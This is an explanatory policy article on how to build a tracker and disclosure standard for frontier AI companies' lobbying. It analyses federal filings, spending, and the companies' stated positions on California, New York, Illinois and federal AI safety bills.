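# Designing a lobbying tracker and disclosure standard for frontier AI developers

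## What a lobbying tracker and a disclosure standard are for

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The largest American ones publish safety commitments, which set out the dangers they will test a model for and what they will do if they find them. They also lobby to influence laws and policies, some of which would turn those commitments into legal duties. A lobbying tracker is a public record of companies' lobbying, with evidence collected and scored by an outside body. A disclosure standard is a list of what a company should publish about its own lobbying. Investors and campaign groups built both for climate policy. The case for building them for AI is that outsiders have a hard time telling whether a developer's lobbying is consistent with its safety commitments.

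Some evidence suggests that they do not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies published in July, concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Google is the clearest example. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. But Google opposed the AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, and a trade association that includes Google opposed a similar bill in Illinois in 2026.

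The finding needs careful handling because the institute is itself an advocate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted its long record of urging aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share its worries. The gaps at the three companies also differ. At Google, the person who talks about risk and the people who lobby work in different parts of the corporation. At OpenAI, the reviewers objected to a position on the Illinois bill that the company reversed within a month, and to a connection with a political fund that opposes AI regulation. At xAI, founder Elon Musk warns about AI and backed the California bill, while the company has taken almost no public position on legislation, which is not the same as opposing it. Whether any of these gaps is a contradiction depends on whose words count as the company's and over what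 period. A tracker needs rules on both before it scores any company.

### Why neither instrument is enough alone

A disclosure standard relies on the company to report on its own lobbying. A fair example is a guide from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (2023), which covers 14 indicators for companies that lobby on climate. They include a public commitment to keep all lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement, a board that is accountable for it, a named responsibility in senior management, and a yearly review. The most important part for outsiders is the misalignment review, in which the company checks where its own lobbying, or that of its associations, conflicts with its commitments, and publishes what it did about each conflict.

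A company can ignore a voluntary standard or follow it selectively, and it judges its own compliance. *Company lobbying and climate change* (Sullivan, Black and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that what firms publish about their social responsibility can differ a good deal from how they behave politically. It also reports that several large energy companies published reviews of their trade associations, often after pressure from investors, and then left or suspended membership of some of them. So the standard had some effect there, but outside pressure contributed.

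Researchers can build a tracker without companies' cooperation by scoring them from statements, filings, testimony and news reports. Outside researchers already score AI companies in a similar way, though mostly on safety practice rather than lobbying. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, uses a rubric based on eight commitments that companies made in 2023 to score each company on its publicly disclosed behavior. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The method's weakness is that it relies on public disclosure. A company that kept a commitment but published nothing about it would score badly, as would one that broke it.

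Lobbying makes this worse because much of it happens in private meetings. The Future of Life Institute admits that its graders struggle to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. For example, the summary of findings in its report lists OpenAI as opposing SB 53, a 2025 California law, but the supporting evidence sheet lists the company as having "no public stance" on it. A published list of OpenAI's positions would have resolved the discrepancy.

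Disclosure gives the tracker evidence it could not otherwise get, and the tracker gives companies some reason to disclose, provided that its scoring does not penalize those that do. The tracker also lets readers compare a company's account with those of other companies and with the public record.

The stakes of lobbying can be large, at least in climate policy, where researchers have tried to measure them. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate for the Waxman-Markey bill, which proposed a national carbon market in the United States and failed in the Senate in 2010. The estimate puts the worldwide social cost of that failure at $467 billion. It also finds that corporate lobbying raised the likelihood of failure by 13%, for an expected cost of about $60 billion. These figures depend on a long chain of modelling and should not be applied to AI. But they show why a company's lobbying on a bill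 that covers every company may matter more than its promise to cut its own emissions or test its own models.

### What counts as lobbying

Legal definitions of lobbying vary from place to place, as *Growing global demands for more transparency on lobbying*, from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), notes. The civil society groups that GRI, which writes corporate reporting standards, heard from want definitions broad enough to include trade associations and public relations campaigns. *The Responsible Lobbying Framework* (2020) adopts a broad definition from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group. That definition covers communicating with officials to influence public decisions and trying to sway public opinion for the same purpose, but excludes ordinary advertising and marketing.

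Lobbying can be classified by who does it and whom it targets. A company lobbies directly when it acts in its own name, including through lobbyists it hires. It lobbies indirectly when trade associations, coalitions, think tanks or other bodies that it belongs to or pays act on its behalf. Inside tactics target officials, through meetings or formal submissions. Outside tactics target public opinion, in the hope that officials will follow it. Direct and indirect lobbying can each use inside or outside tactics.

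| | Inside tactics (officials) | Outside tactics (public opinion) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct lobbying (own name) | A company's lobbyists meet members of Congress | A company runs advertisements about a bill |
| Indirect lobbying (through others) | A trade association sends a legislature written comments | A think tank that a company funds campaigns against a law |

The climate literature uses "direct" and "indirect" lobbying differently. Sullivan and colleagues use "direct" for inside tactics and "indirect" for outside ones, so a trade association's meeting with a minister is direct lobbying in their sense but indirect lobbying in the sense used here.

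The top left box is the easiest to observe. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used federal disclosures to report that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. The disclosures also showed that its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The subjects listed included export controls and AI safety standards, but a list of subjects does not show which side a company took on them.

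Election money is a harder case. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, aims to discourage AI regulation. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). OpenAI says it does not directly fund any super PAC. Anthropic announced a $20 million corporate donation to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI guardrails. A tracker that follows only corporate money will therefore record Anthropic's donation but miss Brockman's. To include executives' personal money, it needs a rule for deciding when an executive is acting for the company.

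The scores also separate direct from indirect lobbying. An organization score rates a company's direct lobbying from 0 to 100. A relationship score uses the same scale to rate the lobbying of associations the company belongs to, with more weight on closer ties. A separate measure, engagement intensity, shows how actively the company lobbies on a subject, whichever side it takes.

### What the lobbying has to agree with

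In lobbying, alignment means agreement between what a company lobbies for and a stated benchmark. The benchmark, which can come from the company or from outside, determines whether a position counts as supportive or opposed. This meaning is unrelated to the technical alignment of AI models, the effort to make them behave as their developers intend.

Climate trackers can use the Paris Agreement, which almost 200 countries have ratified or otherwise joined, as an outside benchmark. No treaty of similar reach sets a goal for AI safety, so anyone who builds an AI tracker on an outside benchmark has to choose the benchmark and defend the choice. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the safety index, has already challenged the index's approach, telling Axios that it penalizes companies that release their models openly.

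A company's own commitments avoid that dispute, since the company can hardly call its own words unfair, but the company can change them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to these policies, complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies write their own safety standards and also judge whether they have met them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near specified danger points. If a company lobbies against a law requiring such pauses and then deletes its pledge to pause, its lobbying will agree with its stated position, and a tracker that checked only current commitments would record an improvement. The obvious remedy is to keep dated copies of every commitment.

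### Three questions that people run together

A company is transparent if it discloses its lobbying, honest if its lobbying matches its own stated safety positions, and pro-safety if it supports strong regulation. Public argument about AI lobbying tends to treat these three separate qualities as one.

An invented bill would require an outside audit before the release of any very large model, and three invented companies lobby on it. Alder says publicly that the law should require such audits, but its lobbyists ask legislators to remove the audit clause. It publishes the letters, the names of the officials it met and the dues it pays to an association that opposes the bill. Alder passes on disclosure but fails on support for regulation and on consistency with its public position. Birch has always said that audits should stay voluntary. It works against the bill through a hired firm and publishes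 nothing about this. Birch fails on disclosure and on support for regulation, but its lobbying matches its stated position. Cedar also says publicly that audits should stay voluntary, which avoids conflict with its trade association. In private it urges the bill's sponsors to keep the audit clause, because it already pays for audits and its rivals do not. Cedar supports strong regulation, but it hides its lobbying and contradicts its public position.

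A score that averaged the three answers would give all three companies the same mark. A tracker that used only public evidence would be worse, because it would catch Alder, the only company that opened its files, and have almost nothing on the others. Birch also shows that a company can easily be consistent if it promises little.

The questions also differ in how much a reader must already believe. Someone who thinks the audit bill is a bad law can still want to know whether Alder disclosed its lobbying and whether it told legislators what it told the public. Only the question about strong regulation requires a view on which laws are strong and whether strong laws are good. A company's opposition to one bill doesn't prove that it opposes strong regulation, since it may object to the drafting or sincerely prefer a national law. Support can also mislead. Sullivan and colleagues describe companies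 that back a mild climate measure to prevent a demanding one.

### The companies and the laws

The companies covered are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which does most of the lobbying relevant to it. By July 2026 xAI was also appearing under the name SpaceXAI, as in *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), but the older name is still more familiar. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba influence policy through other channels, including drafting national technical standards, so a method built on American bills and filings would capture little of their influence.

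A handful of laws and proposals supply most of the evidence on where the five companies stand:

- California's SB 1047 would have required safety testing of the most capable models and let the state's attorney general sue over violations; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- California's SB 53, a narrower successor in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious risks and protect whistleblowers.
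- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state.
- Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, adds independent audits of large developers.
- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and it places safety duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models.

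Federal preemption means that a national law overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, and Congress has considered several versions. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would also make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft goes further on both preemption and safety, according to Stan's September report, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would override state AI laws, but also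 put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

Bills of this sort are hard to score because a company that endorses the Senate draft might want the duty of care or might want the state laws gone. A tracker would have to record the company's position on each clause to show which. More such bills are likely because Democrats, who take back Congress in 2027, want action on AI's worst harms, as Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported in December.

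## What official lobbying filings reveal and leave out

A company's federal lobbying reports show which bills it lobbied on, but not whether it was for or against them. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the US government to file a quarterly report on Form LD-2, and anyone can read these reports online. Each report also shows roughly how much the company spent, which subjects its lobbyists worked on, which parts of government they contacted, and who the lobbyists were.

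### Who has to file

The thresholds for registration are low. Under the *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, a company with in-house lobbyists must register if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each spend at least $1 million on lobbying.

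The definition of a lobbyist matters more. It covers only people who contact officials more than once for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who occasionally flies to Washington usually falls below that threshold. The company must include the cost of the trip in its total, but it does not have to name the executive. In June 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that chief executive Sam Altman would meet administration officials and lawmakers from both parties, according to *Sam Altman*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. OpenAI can leave Altman's name off its report unless Altman spends at least a fifth of his working time on lobbying.

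The law also covers only contacts with certain officials, namely members of Congress and their staff, White House staff, and political appointees in the agencies. It leaves out most senior career civil servants, so a company can discuss a technical standard with an agency's career staff without making what the law calls a lobbying contact.

The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who collect the reports, can check them and query errors, but only the US Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the law.

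### One filing, line by line

Anthropic filed its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March 2026 on April 20. The table below shows the report's main lines. The amount and accounting method come from the government's data record of the same filing, Anthropic (2026).

| Line of the form | What Anthropic reported | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| 13. Amount | $1,560,000 | How much went to each subject or bill |
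| 14. Accounting method | Method A | How its total would compare under another method |
| 15. Issue codes | Computer industry; science and technology; defense | Which of the three took most effort |
| 16. Specific issues | 16 entries, three of them numbered bills | Which side it took and what wording it asked for |
| 17. Bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office | Which people, how often and about what |
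| 18. Lobbyists | Seven names | Who worked on which bill |
| 25. Affiliated organizations | None added | Which associations it pays without helping to run their lobbying |

The lobbying amount a company reports is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It includes staff time, overhead, fees to outside lobbying firms and the share of association dues that pays for lobbying. The outside firms report those fees too, so adding a firm's reports to its client's counts the same money twice. Under Method A, which applies the lobbying law's own definitions, the amount leaves out the cost of placing advertisements that urge voters to contact their representatives. Companies may instead use tax-law definitions, in which case their totals include lobbying of state and local officials and appeals to the public. A tracker should therefore check line 14, which shows the method used, before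 it compares two companies.

The issue codes barely separate lobbying work by subject. Anthropic listed the same 16 items under both "computer industry" and "science and technology", and repeated 11 of them under "defense".

Line 16 of a filing comes closest to showing what a company wants. One of Anthropic's entries there lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, with the note "matters related to export controls and model distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The note doesn't show whether the company's lobbyists asked Congress to tighten the export controls or delete them. Other entries are even broader, such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover almost any bill on AI safety.

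Anthropic's filing does not list the Defense Department among the bodies it contacted. Yet the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon that quarter over how the military could use its models, and it listed military procurement and "acceptable use policy" among its issues. There are several possible innocent explanations. Line 17 covers contacts by lobbyists, so it would omit talks led by executives. It would also omit communications that a government contract required and conversations with officials whom the law does not cover. An outsider cannot tell from the form which of these applies, but an agency's absence does not prove that the company never spoke to it.

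When a company first lists a lobbyist, it must also give any relevant government posts the person held in the previous 20 years. Three of Anthropic's seven lobbyists were newly listed. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the same seven names without these posts, because the company only has to give them once. A tracker that collects only the latest reports would therefore miss them. A tracker should also keep its own copies, since the law requires Congress to keep each report for only six years.

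### How much detail companies give

Anthropic's second-quarter report is more informative than its first. It uses seven issue codes and lists 12 numbered bills, including several on military AI and three on AI and jobs. The Commerce and Treasury departments now appear among the bodies contacted. Some of the added codes are narrow enough to show who worked on what. Under consumer safety, Anthropic listed only two bills, the KIDS Act and the GUARD Act, and two lobbyists, but nothing in the report shows what the lobbyists asked for.

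OpenAI discloses much less. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, OpenAI reported spending $890,000 and named four lobbyists. Its longest description of what they discussed was "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright", and it named no bills. Axios found nearly the same topics in the company's reports for the first two quarters of 2026.

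Guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House says that companies must give a bill's number whenever their lobbying concerns a bill. The number alone is inadequate, according to the guidance, because a long bill may contain many unrelated provisions, and the public should be able to learn the specific issue from the report. OpenAI's entry names no bill, so it meets that standard only if its lobbyists discussed no particular bill all quarter, which is hard to believe given how much the company has at stake in Congress. But the guidance does not have the force of law, and even full compliance would not reveal a company's position on a bill.

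A tracker that measured lobbying activity by counting bills would make Anthropic look far busier than OpenAI, even though part of the gap may just be that Anthropic fills in the form more carefully. Counting bills would also let a company improve its standing by reporting less detail.

Even Anthropic's first two reports for 2026 don't mention preemption, the federal question that matters most for state safety laws. Its lobbyists may still have raised it. The House draft released in June had no bill number to report, and Anthropic's broad entry on AI legislation would cover it, as would OpenAI's "artificial intelligence."

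Federal lobbying reports mostly leave out lobbying on state laws. A company using Method A excludes work aimed only at state officials, so its federal reports need not show anything it did on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. The European Union, California and New York keep their own lobbying registers, which a tracker has to collect separately. A tracker cannot treat a state bill's absence from a federal report as evidence that the company did not lobby on it.

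### The contributions report

A second form, LD-203, covers certain political and honorary payments. Companies registered to lobby and each of their lobbyists file it twice a year. They list contributions totaling $200 or more in the half-year to any one federal candidate, officeholder, party committee or leadership PAC (a fund that a politician uses to support other candidates). They also list payments for events that honor officials, payments to organizations that officials set up or control, and gifts to presidential library foundations and inaugural committees. Each filer certifies that it has not knowingly broken Congress's rules on gifts and travel.

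The form can show that a company's lobbyists gave money to a bill's sponsor or to the chair of the committee considering it, but not why they gave it. A contribution to a legislator who favors AI regulation might be a reward for that position or an attempt to get a chance to argue against it.

Its larger weakness is how much it leaves out. It does not cover contributions to state candidates, though state legislatures have passed most of the AI safety laws in question. It also omits donations to super PACs, which are the largest sums in AI politics. An executive who is not a registered lobbyist does not have to file at all.

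### What the developers spent

Journalists cover spending more than any other part of these reports, and spending has risen fast. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $360,000 and OpenAI $560,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). A year later both had passed $1 million. The figures below for the first half of 2026 come from Anthropic's filing, the Revolving Door Project, Axios and Quartz (2026).

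| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in those six months than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025, Axios reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

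These totals cover everything a company lobbies on. Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying concerns AI in some way. Meta also lobbies on privacy, encryption and children's safety online, and its reports do not show what share of the $5.9 million went to AI.

### Attempts to measure AI lobbying as a whole

The form has no issue code for AI. Anyone who wants an industry-wide figure has to search the descriptions for keywords, and the figure depends heavily on how they search.

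The best-known figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, published in March 2026, which found that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The count leaves out the spending that companies report on their own lobbying, which makes it too low. But it can also include money unrelated to AI when a report mentions AI alongside other subjects, and its keywords include terms that aren't AI in the ordinary sense, such as "smart glasses" and "internet of things". Nobody knows how far this overcounting offsets the missing in-house spending.

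Lobbying filings leave out some of the money that companies pay lobbying firms. Bloomberg Government gives the example of TurbineOne, a defense AI company that works with a lobbying firm on its messaging. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so it discloses no fees from the company.

Comparing such figures over time is also risky. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, June 2026) reported a Bloomberg Government estimate of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year before. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, yet the March article had called $37.2 million, for the last quarter of 2025, a record. The two estimates must have been counted differently, so charting them together would show a jump that is partly due to the difference in counting.

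*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, counts lobbyists rather than dollars. It searches House lobbying data from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few related terms. Anyone whose filings matched at least once in a year counts as an AI lobbyist for that year. By this measure, there were 3,570 AI lobbyists in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Many lobbyists work for several clients, so the report also counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years.

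The growth is too large to be an artifact of the method, although some of it may reflect lobbyists adding a fashionable term to descriptions of work they already did. The total is less certain, because a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked only on AI. A keyword search can also undercount, since it misses lobbyists who wrote "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centers, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out.

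They conclude that the surge of mostly corporate lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their data don't establish this. Corporate clients accounted for 82% of the pairings, but the filings don't show what those clients asked for. The count also includes unions and advocacy groups, some of which presumably wanted more regulation.

Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, counted every lobbyist who worked for six large technology and AI companies in the first quarter of 2026, whatever the subject. It found 307, including 86 for Meta (*Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, 2026). Public Citizen had found 55 for Meta in all of 2025. The difference need not mean that Meta hired more lobbyists, because Public Citizen left out those whose filings did not mention AI.

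In *Feeling the Elephant*, Cain Hillier of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub tried to sort the filings by AI policy issue and describes the results as mixed. One obstacle was that filings can group many issues under a single payment. In late 2024, for example, Microsoft paid the firm West Front Strategies $60,000 to lobby on a list of issues that included artificial intelligence, cloud computing, privacy and government surveillance. Hillier could not tell whom the lobbyists spoke to, or which issues they discussed at length and which they barely mentioned.

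Ambiguous words were the other obstacle. "Safety" might refer to protecting children from harmful content or to preventing AI systems from acting against human intentions, and technology companies lobby on both. "Preemption" was an even worse search term, since nearly all the filings that matched it concerned financial institutions. Few people applied the term to state AI laws before mid-2025. The search supported Hillier's view that large technology companies dominate the volume of lobbying on AI, but it could not establish what they were lobbying for. A better search would not have helped, because the forms do not include that information.

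At least one public tracker already uses this kind of data. *Tracking Big Tech's Lobbying Web* (2026) counts $1.3 billion in federal lobbying since 2020 by seven companies and the associations, think tanks and coalitions they belong to. It makes it easy to see which groups several companies have in common. Its publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, is an advocacy group that wants tighter rules for the industry.

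The project's $1.3 billion total probably overstates the money spent. It includes reports from hired firms, although companies with their own lobbyists already count those fees in their totals, and the project's method note mentions no correction for the overlap. It also includes each association's full spending, regardless of who else is a member. The page presents the total as spending to "kill off" legislation, but a note at the bottom correctly states that a group's inclusion doesn't imply any particular lobbying position. The data would look the same if some of the money had gone to support those bills.

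### Why spending is a poor measure of alignment

Anthropic spent over 50% more than OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026. These figures are equally consistent with opposite judgments of Anthropic. Readers might consider it the worse offender if they see lobbying as a way to block regulation, or the more committed company if they believe it lobbies for safety laws.

Even careful coverage sometimes confuses how much AI companies spend with which policies they support. A POGO article notes that companies' stances vary and that some favor more oversight, but it also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's donation to a group that backs pro-regulation candidates contradicts his claim, but LD-2 filings do not cover that donation.

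Some of the spending may have little to do with supporting or opposing safety laws. Anthropic's record spending in the first quarter coincided with its Pentagon dispute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline, and Axios described a scramble to negotiate. A company in that position would hire lobbyists whatever it thought of audits or incident reporting. Spending also doesn't track influence very closely, since a call from a well-known chief executive costs little and a long campaign by hired firms can fail.

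A tracker can use spending as one rough input when estimating engagement intensity, but the list of bills is more useful. It is a dated, official record that a company lobbied on a particular bill. The tracker's staff can compare it with the company's letters, testimony and public statements to see whether the company ever took a side. If the company has published nothing about the bill, they can ask what position it took.

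## What companies have said about AI safety laws, in public and in private

Letters, testimony and public endorsements show which side a company took, which lobbying filings omit. The better ones also show which clauses the company wanted changed, and when. They are hard to code as support or opposition because AI companies seldom take either position outright on a safety bill. More often, companies ask for amendments, attach conditions, or say nothing while an association objects.

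### The public record

The table below covers six laws and proposals. For the years up to 2025, it draws mainly on two evidence tables from the Future of Life Institute, which link to company letters and press reports. "None found" marks a gap in the record and does not mean the company was neutral.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (lobbying in 2022–23) | None found | Sought lighter duties for general-purpose models | Opposed classing such models as "high-risk" | Sought lighter duties and an exemption for open models | None found |
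| SB 1047 (2024) | "Support if Amended", then qualified support | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Registered "concerns" and argued against it | None of its own; Musk backed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | None on the bill itself; urged California to follow federal rules | None of its own; an association opposed it | None during passage; mild praise afterwards | None found |
| RAISE Act (2025) | None found in 2025; said in 2026 that it had supported the law | None found in 2025 | None of its own; associations opposed it | None of its own; associations opposed it | None found |
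| SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Endorsed | None of its own; an association opposed it | None found | None found |
| Federal preemption | Opposed without a strong federal standard | Supported | Supported | Supported | None found |

Anthropic has the longest record of public support for AI safety laws. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had helped to pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the Future of Life Institute listed no Anthropic position on the RAISE Act in 2025, and Jack Clark, the co-founder who led the company's policy work, publicly criticized the bill that year. Anthropic may have begun to support it as legislators changed the text, but only a dated statement of support could show when.

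Google and Meta wrote to SB 1047's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to object to the bill. They left it to their associations to publicly oppose the later state bills in the table. Meta's formal position on SB 1047 was "concerns", which is milder than opposition, but Meta wrote in its letter that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. A tracker that recorded only the formal position would understate Meta's objections.

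xAI's column is nearly empty. The exception is a post in which Elon Musk wrote that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, citing more than 20 years of his own advocacy for AI regulation. Musk did not mention any company policy. The post belongs in the record as an executive's statement, linked to xAI but separate from it.

The most debatable entry is OpenAI's for SB 53, which the Future of Life Institute lists as "no public stance." While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI wrote to Governor Newsom that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety, and urged California to align with federal and global guidelines. The Institute quotes this letter under preemption, but it is also evidence of OpenAI's position on SB 53, because the company was asking the governor not to add state requirements and the bill would add them. A tracker should file each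 document under every proposal it is relevant to.

Meta's entry has the opposite problem. Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction that left room for improvement, but only after the legislature had passed it. Although Newsom had yet to sign the bill, counting this praise as support would credit Meta for help it did not give before the vote.

In 2025 the European Union issued a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A signature shows that a company will accept a rule now that it exists, but it is little evidence of what the company asked for while officials were writing the rule.

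Summaries of letters can mislead, so each entry needs a link to the letter itself. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because of the bill's requirements for outside evaluations and incident reports. Reuters reported that OpenAI instead objected because it thought the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty. Preferring federal regulation is different from opposing the requirements themselves. The institute also says Meta objected to the bill's "licensing", although SB 1047 contained no licensing scheme. The error could be Meta's or the institute's, and a company's score should not depend on whose it was.

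### Conditional support for SB 1047

Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 shows how hard a request for amendments is to code. In July 2024 the company sent the California Assembly's Appropriations Committee a letter offering support if legislators changed the bill. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic asked them to:

- remove civil penalties for violations that had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk to public safety;
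- abolish the Frontier Model Division, a state office that the bill would have created to oversee advanced models;
- drop a rule that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power;
- delete mentions of criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury".

Each of these changes would have removed something from the bill. The committee passed an amended version on August 15, and six days later Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. The amendments removed the division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, but kept the identity checks and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before harm.

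Amodei's letter to Newsom is best known for saying that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but the next sentence begins, "However, we are not certain of this". Amodei set out the bill's pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision" and never asked Newsom to sign it. Some readers have coded the letter as cautious support and others as neutrality. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests that a single label isn't enough to describe the position it takes.

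Amodei gave a fuller account in a long post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reproduces in Chinese translation. He wrote that the large AI companies hated the bill, and that Newsom was almost certain to veto it unless at least one of them became neutral. By his account, he spent hours a day on the text for several weeks, drafted alternative versions and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position.

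By Amodei's account, the amendments were an attempt to save the bill. Safety advocates saw a company with a reputation for caution helping to remove the provisions that would have let the state act before a disaster. Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so the outcome doesn't settle who was right. Amodei was also a participant describing events two years later, and the most useful parts of his account concern private conversations.

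A tracker can avoid judging motives by separately recording the effect of each requested amendment, measured against the benchmark, and the company's position on the bill as it stood on a given date. Anthropic's July requests would count as weakening enforcement, and its August letter as weak support for the amended bill. Averaging the two would hide that the company moved towards support although legislators had rejected many of its requests. That movement is informative because a company that gets most of what it asked for and still opposes the bill probably wanted it to fail.

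The conditions a company attaches to its position can also expire. In the 2024 letter, Anthropic argued against detailed rules because the science of AI safety was immature, but added that they could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". In June 2026, Amodei called for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory technical testing. A tracker that compared only the two positions would record a reversal. If it also recorded the condition, it would show that the company had done roughly what it said it would, roughly when it said it would. Vague conditions deserve less credit because one such as "when the science is ready" would not have committed Anthropic to anything.

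### Audits and liability in Illinois

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires independent audits, but in the same year it backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the bill's main provision would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models, on conditions that include not having caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that the shield would cover the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would apply even if a model had helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

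Anthropic announced in April that it opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, speaking for the company, said that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection the bill offered, since a reckless developer would have remained liable. But a developer that was careless but not reckless would have had a defense after a catastrophe, and ordinary negligence law is meant to deter carelessness.

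OpenAI's positions on SB 315 and SB 3444 are compatible. A company may accept audits before a disaster and want protection from lawsuits after one, and may even see that protection as a fair return for submitting to audits. But against a benchmark of strong regulation, SB 315 counts as a step forward because it adds a duty, while SB 3444 counts as a step back because it removes a reason to be careful. Averaging the two would make OpenAI look neutral, even though it took a clear position on each. Scoring audits and liability separately shows both positions.

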